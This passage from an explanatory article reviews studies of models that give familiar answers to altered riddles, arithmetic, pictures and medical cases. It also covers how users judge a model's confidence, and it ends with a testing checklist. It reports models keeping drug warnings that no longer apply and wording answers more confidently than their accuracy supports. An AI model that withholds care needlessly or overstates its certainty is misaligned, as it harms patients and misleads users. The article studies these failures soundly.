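The researchers either stated the rule or left the model to infer it from examples. The table shows the share of correct answers. A model that ignored the change would score about 20%, because some changes leave the ordinary answer correct.

| Model | 8 examples, no rule | 512 examples, no rule | Rule, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
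|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 87% | 84% | 96% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61% | 65% | 84% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 47% | 71% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 51% | 82% | 82% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano used their reasoning modes, while the other two models don't have one. The reasoning models were much better at working out a rule from examples, but when the prompt stated the rule, they did little better than Qwen2.5-72B.

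With both the rule and the examples, GPT-5 almost closed the gap. Some of its errors without examples may have come from vague instructions. An instruction such as "the place values of digits were reversed" might not make clear how to apply the rule to the whole sum, whereas examples would show how.

O'Brien and colleagues found that, with more examples, Qwen2.5-72B gave the ordinary answer less often but misapplied the new rule more often. When the change involved swapping or reversing digits, it still frequently gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples. They don't break down GPT-5's errors in the same way, so it is unclear how many of its remaining errors were ordinary answers.

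Extra training on ordinary mathematics made adapting harder. With 64 examples and no stated rule, a general version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 35%. A version specialised in mathematics scored 20%, no better than if it had ignored the examples. We would expect something similar from the invented numbers for the cowboy, since more exposure to the usual answer means more evidence is needed to overcome it.

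Smaller models trained with reinforcement learning also struggled. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on ordinary mathematics and then replaced a rule in each test problem with a false one. The larger model's accuracy fell from 75% to 41%, and the smaller one's from 64% to 36%. In one problem, addition and subtraction came before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20, but the model used the normal order.

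These figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the failures, because the researchers don't report how the models did on the changed problems before that training. An unfamiliar rule may also be harder to apply, even for a model that never reverts to the old one.

### Did the user mistype?

The cowboy calculation can also serve as a defence of the models. Of the 25 passages with the Monday wording, 20 come from writers who meant the original riddle. If users are like those writers, a model that answers "the horse" gives four out of five of them the answer they wanted.

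Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that looking for a trick in anything that resembles a riddle is statistically rational. They reply that the model still isn't checking whether this particular question contains a trick. That describes the failure fairly, but it doesn't show that expecting a trick is a bad guess.

A better reply is that people who quote a riddle online may not resemble people who ask an assistant a question. Someone who has changed the boat's load limit in a puzzle may want the answer for that boat. The model could also help users who meant either version by answering the question as written and adding a sentence to say that it resembles a famous riddle with a different answer.

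Jang and colleagues found that some reasoning models blamed unexpected conditions in a problem on typos or bad translation. One prompt said that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model took this for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. A user is unlikely to write such a sentence by accident, so the model wasn't sensibly correcting a mistake.

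If the models were mainly correcting what they took to be mistakes in the problems, telling them the wording was right should have removed most of the errors. When Yan and colleagues did so, it made little difference on text problems. On image problems, the average loss in score fell only from 35 points to 31, though GPT-4.5's score on the altered versions rose from 18% to 41%.

Jang and colleagues tried three such notes on Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on. The best one raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 43% on the altered AIME problems and from 31% to 41% on the altered MATH500 problems. The other two added 1 to 8 points. Even with the best note, the model was only about as accurate as it was without reasoning mode. Correcting supposed typos may explain a fair share of this model's errors, but it still made many with the best note.

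To check whether the models had overlooked the change, Jang and colleagues had another model read the start of each answer and judge whether it reflected the conditions of the altered question. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B passed this check in 96% of its answers with reasoning mode on, but only 38% of those answers were correct. With reasoning mode off, it passed in 84%, and 74% of those were correct.

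The check was lenient, because one early step that resembled the correct solution was enough to pass. The result alone also can't rule out typo correction, since a model might restate a condition and then treat it as the user's mistake. But it makes careless reading an unlikely explanation for most of the errors.

The arithmetic tests are the hardest to explain as helpful guessing. O'Brien and colleagues told every model that it was in a world where mathematical notation had changed, so there was no mistake to correct. Qwen2.5-72B still often gave the ordinary answer.

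### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this mistake in 1981, and it became known as the Moses illusion. People can make it even when they know that some questions contain errors. Far fewer people make it when Moses is replaced by someone who has less in common with Noah, such as Nixon.

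People make a mistake similar to popular-answer bias. A familiar question brings up a stored answer, and people overlook a wrong detail if it fits the setting well enough. This can happen even when they have the right knowledge.

The defence that the question was mistyped works better for the Moses question than for an altered riddle. Someone who asks about Moses probably wants to know about the animals on the ark, and "two" is the right answer to that. In an altered riddle, the change makes the famous answer wrong. The errors also differ, because a person who says "two" has usually not noticed the name, whereas a reasoning model may write down the changed condition and then argue its way back to the original one.

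People can also learn when a trick is likely. Fascendini and colleagues cite research in which children aged three to seven gradually learned to tell questions that need an inventive answer from ones that don't. The adults in their own study mostly hadn't seen the riddles before. For a fairer comparison with the models, people would have to memorize the original riddles and then answer the altered versions some weeks later.

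## Does training on images or experience supply what text leaves out?

Longer reasoning gives a model more text to work with, but the model wrote that text itself. Another possible remedy is to train models on sources other than text, such as photographs, simulations or the results of their own actions. Whether this should help depends on what text lacks, and researchers disagree about that.

### The octopus on the cable

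Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, even in principle. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, as they use the word, connects those marks to what a speaker wants to convey, which usually concerns something outside language. They illustrate the argument with a story:

1. Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable.
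2. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes well because it resembles earlier small talk.
4. The other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, and no earlier message resembles this one, so it can't help.

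The titles of the two papers on the colours of objects, *The World of an Octopus* and *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, come from this story.

One reply to Bender and Koller's thought experiment is that the octopus had too little to read. A language model learns from millions of writers, some of whom describe bears, sticks and fights in detail, and their sentences carry indirect evidence about the world. Bender and Koller could answer that a model that had read more would still fail in a more unusual emergency. That may be true, but how unusual the emergency has to be matters a great deal to users.

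Another reply is that text preserves some of the structure of what people perceive. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the distances between colour words inside text-only models with the distances between the same colours in a colour space based on human vision. The two sets of distances agreed significantly, more so for warm colours than for cool ones. A model can therefore learn from text alone that orange is closer to red than to blue, though this doesn't connect the words to the colours people see.

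*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, notes that the claim has caused confusion as well as debate. Some of the confusion may arise because the argument is about meaning, not accuracy, so it doesn't directly predict how often a model will be wrong. Roughly, though, if the main problem is that models lack a connection to the world, they should fail when a question departs from anything people have written, and images or experience should help more than extra text. If text carries enough indirect evidence about the world, errors should shrink as models get better at using it.

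The banana results fit the second prediction, since larger text-only models got most colours right. The car wash question looks more like the bear example, but many models that failed it seem to have known that the car had to be at the car wash. Neither view explains why a model would answer that the horse is called Friday when the question contains everything needed for the right answer.

### What blind people know about animals

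People blind from birth offer a partial comparison. They can touch, hear and move around, so they have much more than text, but they must learn about colour without seeing it.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to compare animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed substantially on everything except colour.

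Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from other knowledge, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can work out that they have fur and are shaped something like birds, but can infer little about their colour. If blind people learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, colour should have been the easiest feature to learn, because sighted people found it the easiest to put into words.

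Reporting bias may help explain the disagreement about colour, since sighted people seldom need to mention that an elephant is grey. Large language models may do well on colour because they process far more words than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so even rarely stated facts come up many times.

### Learning from labelled photographs

Photographs show the colours that writers leave out. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, built ViComTe, a test of what models know about the appearance of more than 5,000 things. They started with Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people had labelled the objects and their properties.

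To get each noun's distribution of colours, they counted how often each colour word was attached to it, dropped rare pairs, and merged similar shades, so that "maroon" became "red". They did the same for shape and material. For size, they sorted nouns by hand into five groups, from tiny things such as pills to huge ones such as mountains, and paired nouns from different groups.

These colour distributions correlated much more strongly with the ratings of Paik and colleagues' crowdworkers (0.64) than distributions from Wikipedia did (0.33). In Wikipedia, the top colour for a penguin was blue, because there is a species called the blue penguin. The photographs also gave some odd results, such as black as the top colour for a mouse, because most of the mice in them were computer mice.

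Zhang and colleagues then compared BERT, trained on text, with Oscar, a model of similar design trained on images and captions. The table also includes a version of BERT that learned to imitate Oscar's outputs using only the text of captions. For colour, shape and material, the table gives the share of things for which the model's top answer matched the most common label, after the researchers had tuned the prompts automatically. The size scores measure how well a model sorted things into larger and smaller. They are from before the tuning, because tuning lowered them.

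| Property | BERT (text) | Oscar (images and text) | BERT trained to imitate Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47% | 68% | 65% |
| Shape | 76% | 81% | 83% |
| Material | 45% | 66% | 66% |
| Size, "larger than" | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Size, "smaller than" | 67% | 68% | 61% |

Images helped most with colour and material and made almost no difference to size. Oscar may have had an advantage because its training data included Visual Genome, but CLIP, whose training data was unrelated to Visual Genome, did about as well in a separate test.

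Part of the gain came from the words in captions, not the pictures. A version of BERT trained from scratch on captions alone matched human colour judgements better than ordinary BERT did, though not as well as Oscar. Every model in the colour comparison still matched Wikipedia more closely than it matched people's judgements.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude, on thin evidence, that larger models do no better. The larger BERT has identical colour scores before and after prompt tuning, while every other model improved greatly, so the tuning may have failed or someone may have copied the wrong figures. All these models were small by current standards, and Liu and colleagues found large gains on colour in text-only models the same year. ViComTe is better evidence that images helped models of that period than that models could never have learned the same things from text.

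### Captions leave out the obvious too

A model can learn from a photograph without a caption, but it usually needs words to learn what people call the things in it. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2016), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, addressed the problem that people label only what they think is worth mentioning. Meg Mitchell, who raised the black sheep example, was one of them. They split the chance that someone will use a label into two parts, which in simplified notation gives:

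$$P(y \mid I) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} P(y \mid z, I) \, P(z \mid I)$$

- $I$ is the image and $y$ means that a person mentions the label, such as "yellow".
- $z$ is 1 if the property is really there and 0 if it isn't.
- $P(z \mid I)$ is the chance that the property is there, which is what a good image classifier should learn.
- $P(y \mid z, I)$ is the chance that someone mentions it, given whether it is there.

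The last factor plays the same role as the reporting rate. Without it, a classifier would treat a missing "yellow" as evidence that the banana is some other colour. Misra and colleagues showed that a model can learn the patterns in these omissions and so partly correct for them.

Most training on captions doesn't correct for this. Kamath and colleagues found that captions rarely mention position, number, absence or time, and they tested models on all four. For absence, a model had to choose the correct caption from four of the form "a photo of a cup that is not red". For time, it had to decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event.

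| Model | Position | Negation | Counting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small version | 31% | 12% | 43% | 59% |
| CLIP, much larger version | 28% | 13% | 59% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88% | 41% | 84% | 81% |
| OpenAI o1 | 98% | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 11% | 50% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

CLIP did worse than guessing on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not" and choose a property the object had. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and training. More computation steadily improved counting, but reaching human accuracy would have taken several orders of magnitude more. The extra computation barely helped with negation and didn't help with position or time.

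The paper's title claims that scale can't overcome the problem. This holds for CLIP and ordinary web captions, but o1 largely solved two of the four tasks. OpenAI has not said what data it used, so we can't tell whether scale, better captions or something else made the difference. Molmo's developers had asked people to describe counts and positions, and Molmo did much better than CLIP on those two tasks.

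When Kamath and colleagues wrote instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, 52% of captions contained negation and 44% mentioned time, compared with 2% each under COCO's instructions. They couldn't afford to collect a whole training set this way. Instead they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 50% to 54%, compared with 51% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the benefit of training on better captions is still untested.

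### Animals with an extra leg

In the tests described so far, models had to recall a fact or match a caption to an ordinary picture. Researchers have also tested models with pictures that contradict something the models have learned.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals and to change famous logos, for example by giving Adidas a fourth stripe. They made similar changes to flags, chess sets and game boards, then asked five leading models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

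All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. Their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17%, and only 2% for animals' legs. About 76% of all answers matched the usual count. Even when asked whether a five-legged dog had four legs, the models usually answered yes.

Vo and colleagues also drew new grids in which one cell broke the pattern of the cells around it, and the models described that cell correctly only 22% of the time. No text or famous picture could have taught the models what that cell should contain, so fame can't explain all of their errors. Some tasks were also hard for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

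*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces an easier and more closely matched test. It has 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. People got 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the altered pictures right, but each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes.

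Sixteen newer models averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures. The usual count made up 77% of their errors, which would have been spread over several numbers if the models were just bad at counting. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on the originals, 96.9%, but got 47.5% of the altered pictures right. Models were more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

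A model can answer correctly about a picture and then give the same answer after the picture changes. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly counted the parts in 138 of Vo and colleagues' original pictures. It gave the same number for 131 of the altered versions.

*BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3.8-27B got 75% right, Claude Haiku 5.5 got 63% and GPT-6 Luna got 51%. These scores are far above 17%, but they come from a different selection of questions, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is progress. On the new pictures in *CounterCount*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 62%.

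The problem extends beyond counting and varies with the type of image. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on questions about medical images fell from 61% to 32% when the images were altered to contradict what is usual. On industrial images, its accuracy rose from 73% on the originals to 85% on the altered versions.

### Does the model have the evidence?

The model's image-processing part usually captured the extra leg, but the rest of the model mostly didn't use that information and gave the usual count. When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image-processing part's output, it got the leg count right 95% of the time.

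Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to use this information. One was to increase the models' attention (the internal weight they give each part of the input) to the parts to be counted.

| Change | Models | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Telling the model that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
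| Turning on the reasoning mode | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points |

The gain from attention comes from the best of 12 settings for each model, so it is probably a little too high. All four changes helped, but none came close to closing the gap with people.

Unlike reporting bias, these errors come from giving too much weight to a true fact. Real rabbits do have two ears, and text and photographs agree about this. Models make a similar mistake when they give a famous answer to an altered riddle. As with the riddles, some doubt is reasonable, because a fifth leg in an ordinary photograph is more likely to be a tail or a trick of the light than a real leg. But such doubt is probably not the main reason for the errors, since telling the models that the pictures were altered helped by only 4 points.

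Researchers disagree about where the expectation comes from. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the language-model part of the system. Alzahrani and colleagues found that replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, and concluded that the source must be on the visual side. Their test shows that a picture is enough to trigger the expectation, but a model could recognise a parrot in the picture and then rely on what it learned about parrots from text. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by training models on the same images with different text.

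Image generators seem to have the same tendency. Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes similar difficulty in generating unusual pictures, though some pictures were rejected only because they were unclear or badly drawn. Training new models on generated images may therefore give them even fewer examples of exceptions than training on photographs would.

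### Illusions that aren't there

Famous optical illusions provide another test, because the web contains both the pictures and their explanations. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) took ten of them and removed the trick from each. In the original Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In Ullman's version, the two circles really are unequal. He also turned the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit into an ordinary duck.

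GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision described most of these false illusions as real illusions. They described nearly all of them that way when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures Ullman included as controls. Five other models showed this pattern less, but they answered poorly overall. Ullman didn't test people, but probably few would be unsure about the duck.

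Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether newer models respond to the picture or only recognise the illusion. He made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. One was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. If he reversed the fins, the other line should look longer. Among answers that chose a side, he measured the share that followed the illusion:

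$$D = \frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{ill}}$ counts answers that match the illusion and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts answers on the opposite side. A model that always answered "top" would score 0.5, because reversing the fins changes which line looks longer. Sonnet scored 1.00 on the Müller-Lyer drawings, so its answers depended on the fins. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer to fewer than 1% of the questions across all the illusions.

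With other figures, recognition still led the models to wrong answers. In the Kanizsa illusion, notches in three discs make people see a triangle that nobody has drawn. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which should remove the triangle, but the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. He had no human results for his drawings and tested models from only one company. His study suggests that current models use the picture in some cases and rely on the familiar figure in others, so we can't tell which they did from a correct answer about a famous image.

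### Learning by doing

If models already have the visual evidence, they may need a better way to examine it more than they need more pictures. A person who was unsure how many legs the dog had would point at each one in turn. Vo and colleagues let o4-mini use tools to crop and enlarge the pictures, but its accuracy rose only from 23% to 25%, partly because it used the tools on just 30% of the questions.

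*BaseRSI* got a larger gain by changing the model itself. It edited Qwen3.8-27B's internal numbers so that the model processed images in finer detail and followed a counting procedure. The model's score on the 128 questions rose from 75% to 91%. Finer detail alone raised it to only 78%, so most of the gain depended on the procedure. *BaseRSI* developed the method partly on other questions from the same benchmark, but the model also improved by an average of 6 points on five benchmarks kept aside for testing.

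Acting on objects could give a model evidence that doesn't depend on what people write. In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) trained a model by letting it act on objects in a simulated house, where it could learn, for example, that glass cups break when thrown but plastic ones don't. They then connected it to a language model. Given an action described in English, the combined system predicted the result correctly more than 80% of the time, over 10 percentage points better than a text-based model 100 times its size.

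That benefit of experience was measured in a world that programmers built. They decided which objects could break, and a simulator without a car wash can't teach a model that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Video is also selective, because people are more likely to film weddings and goals than someone breathing. A robot that recorded everything it did would avoid this selection, but it would learn only about the places where it worked.

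The idea that training on video or robot experience would correct errors learned from text is more a proposal than a result. A direct test would be to train two models on the same text, give only one of them physical experience, and ask both about tasks that neither had practised. If the experienced model did better only on objects it had handled, it would have gained some missing facts. If its plan for a trip to the car wash also included bringing the car, it would have learned something more general about what plans require.

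## What do these errors mean for people who rely on a model's answers?

Images, longer reasoning and better prompts still leave some errors, so people who use a model have to decide which answers to check. An invented birthday looks just like a real one, and most users can't see the probabilities behind an answer, so they often have only its wording to judge by.

### How far people trust each phrase

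*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and asking the model to express its certainty raised it to 65%.

Across the prompts that asked for reasoning, certainty or both, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a doubtful one. Answers with confident phrases were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with doubtful phrases and 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore somewhat informative, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. Some prompts asked for "expressions of certainty", which probably added unjustified confident wording to some answers.

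The researchers then asked 25 Americans to play a quiz about obscure capital cities with an imaginary assistant called Marvin. The players saw only the start of Marvin's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later.

| Start of the reply | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm extremely certain it's" | 100% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| Plain answers, with no such phrase | 86% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
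| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

People trusted a plain answer about as much as one that claimed to be sure. Since 95% of the models' ordinary answers were plain, readers would probably have taken nearly all of them as confident. Phrases that express partial confidence are harder to use. "Likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but about 17 of the 25 players relied on an answer with "likely" and 6 on one with "probable".

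In a longer version of the game, new players learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's wording matched his accuracy, they chose well 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and chose well in only 86% of the rounds with accurate wording. A group that saw five correct answers in doubtful wording recovered to 98%. With 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but a few confident errors seem to have made people worse at using accurate wording.

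### Where the confident tone comes from

Post-training seems to be partly responsible. Zhou and colleagues found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used doubtful phrases more often than confident ones, while versions trained on human preferences did the reverse. They also tested an open reward model, a program that scores answers during such training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86.

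The human judgements used to train that reward model also tended to go against expressions of doubt, but only slightly. Such phrases appeared in 4.47% of the answers people preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. People may have rejected some of the hedged answers because they were worse in other ways. The reward-model test avoids this problem because it scored opening phrases without answers, but it covers only one reward model. A bias against doubt would add to the incentive to guess that ordinary grading already creates.

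### What the model computes and what readers infer

Even a model with a good internal sign of its own errors may fail to pass it on. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities, which the readers never saw, using a measure called the AUC:

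$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

$C_{\text{right}}$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer, and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
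|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but their explanations gave readers little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The study probably overstates the size of this error, because the researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

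In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Readers followed these cues, but they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement).

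Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's probability. In those trials, readers' estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that hedging in line with the model's probability would help, but the researchers selected the trials afterwards and did not run an experiment in which every reader saw matched wording.

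Models have changed since these two studies, and some now decline to answer far more readily, so the rates of hedging may be out of date. People's reactions to "I think" have probably changed less. But hedging can warn readers only if the model is less confident when it is wrong, and a model given an altered version of a famous question may answer the original with high confidence.

### One changed detail in a medical case

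Altered questions matter in medicine because patients often differ from the textbook case in a single respect. *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions* (2025), from the New York hospital group Mount Sinai, describes an early study in which Shelly Soffer and others gave several commercial models altered versions of well-known ethics puzzles. In one original puzzle, parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the altered version, the parents have already agreed, but many models still recommended overriding a refusal. The hospital's account doesn't include error rates.

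*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 clinical questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes blood thinners, which often points to bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. When asked about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 invented a cuff for the forehead. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the questions have no unaltered versions for comparison.

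*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of medical cases. The second case in each pair changes the deciding evidence so that it points to a different disease. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the original case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis for 52% of the altered cases, reached the new diagnosis for only 29%, and gave neither for the rest. By the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the original diagnosis 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time.

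These rates don't estimate how often models misdiagnose real patients. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 got only 54% of the originals right. A language model rewrote the cases, but physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96%. A panel of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already approved the altered cases, and all three models also took the test. Models may therefore recognise a correct diagnosis when someone proposes it but fail to reach it themselves.

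### Warnings that outlast their reason

The most informative study for users is *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 models on rules about when a drug is unsafe. It separates mistakes on single fixed cases from mistakes on paired cases, in which a change to the patient's age, kidney function or condition alters whether a rule applies. The last column counts a pair as correct only if the model got both versions right.

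| Model | Fixed cases | Paired cases | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 63% | 70% | 62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 48% | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| MedGemma 27B | 68% | 51% | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Lingshu 32B | 64% | 53% | 61% | 54% | 26% |
| Average of 28 models | 64% | 45% | 58% | 37% | 20% |

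All 28 models did worse on the paired cases, and 25 were better at applying a warning than at dropping one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also handled altered riddles well, was one of the three exceptions.

One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol when an older patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. The patient in the question has a clearance of 52. Lingshu 32B, a medical model, concluded that none of the listed drugs needed a lower dose, but then recommended reducing the tramadol. As in this case, models mentioned the changed information in 86% of the answers where they wrongly kept a warning.

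Some of the drop from fixed to paired cases may have other causes, because the two sets contain different questions. After a warning lapses, the correct answer is also often "None of the above", which models might avoid for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the result resembles the selectivity scores for car washes and couches, where models acted on absent conditions more often than they missed real ones.

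If a model mistakenly keeps a warning, a patient in pain could go without an adequate dose. A doctor who assumed the model was harmless because it was cautious would miss this risk.

### Why exam scores don't reveal the problem

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 scored 96.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 45% of Hou and colleagues' paired cases right. Both results can be accurate, because an exam mostly asks about diseases and drugs in their usual form. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) likewise point out in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a near-perfect score on MedQA, a widely used medical test, could come from reasoning or from matching familiar patterns.

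Even an exam that includes some unusual cases can hide failures on them. Its overall score is

$$A = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

where $q$ is the share of unusual questions, $a$ is the accuracy on ordinary ones and $b$ is the accuracy on unusual ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the questions are unusual and that a model gets 98% of the ordinary ones and 45% of the unusual ones right. Its score is 96.9%. If it got every unusual question right, its score would rise only to 98.0%, a difference that few people would notice on a leaderboard.

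Average scores also don't show the direction of a model's errors. MedGemma 27B and Lingshu 32B have nearly the same score on the paired cases, but MedGemma is much worse at dropping a warning than at applying one, while Lingshu's errors are more evenly divided. Errors in one direction don't cancel out over many patients, so a clinic that relied on MedGemma would tend to withhold the same drugs from the same kinds of people.

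### A check to run before relying on a model

A user can look for these problems with questions from their own work. The check takes 300 answers per model:

1. Write 20 familiar questions with known answers.
2. Change one detail in each so that the correct answer changes. In some, add a condition that matters, and in others remove one.
3. Write 20 questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a dose that depends on a weight the question leaves out.
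4. Ask each of the 60 questions five times, in a new conversation each time, with the settings used for real work.
5. Count the three groups separately, and record when an altered question gets the old answer.

A person rather than a model should write the altered versions, and someone who hasn't seen the originals should check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make the smallest change to a clinical case that would reverse the answer. Going by its breakdown of the failures, only about a quarter of the 900 attempts worked. Most often, the change left the correct answer the same.

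Here are invented results for two models:

| Out of 100 answers in each group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals: right | 96 | 81 |
| Originals: declined | 0 | 5 |
| Altered: right | 52 | 78 |
| Altered: old answer | 41 | 9 |
| Altered: another wrong answer | 5 | 11 |
| Altered: declined | 2 | 2 |
| Unanswerable: declined | 44 | 33 |

Each model gave 192 correct responses out of 300 (64%), but Model A is better for routine questions, and Model B is better if cases often differ from the usual pattern. Neither is safe to rely on when information may be missing. If a model declined everything, you could see it in the row for declined originals.

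Five answers to the same question are not as informative as answers to five different questions. With $k$ questions asked $m$ times each, the effective number of answers is

$$n = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is 0 if answers to the same question are unrelated and 1 if the model is always right or always wrong on a given question. For 20 questions asked five times, $n$ lies between 100 and 20. Model A's 52% on altered questions therefore has a margin of error between about 10 and 22 points.

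The true margin is probably nearer the top of that range. Kim and colleagues asked each question 15 times. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 was right at least 11 times on 45% and wrong at least 11 times on 40%. Even with the largest margins, Model A's 44-point drop from the original to the altered questions would be too big to attribute to chance. The 26-point difference between the two models on the altered questions might be due to chance, so a user choosing between them should test them on more questions.

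The repeats are still useful because they show whether a user could catch an error by asking again. If Model A gave the old answer all five times to 7 of the altered questions, a user who repeated one of those questions would get the same wrong answer each time.

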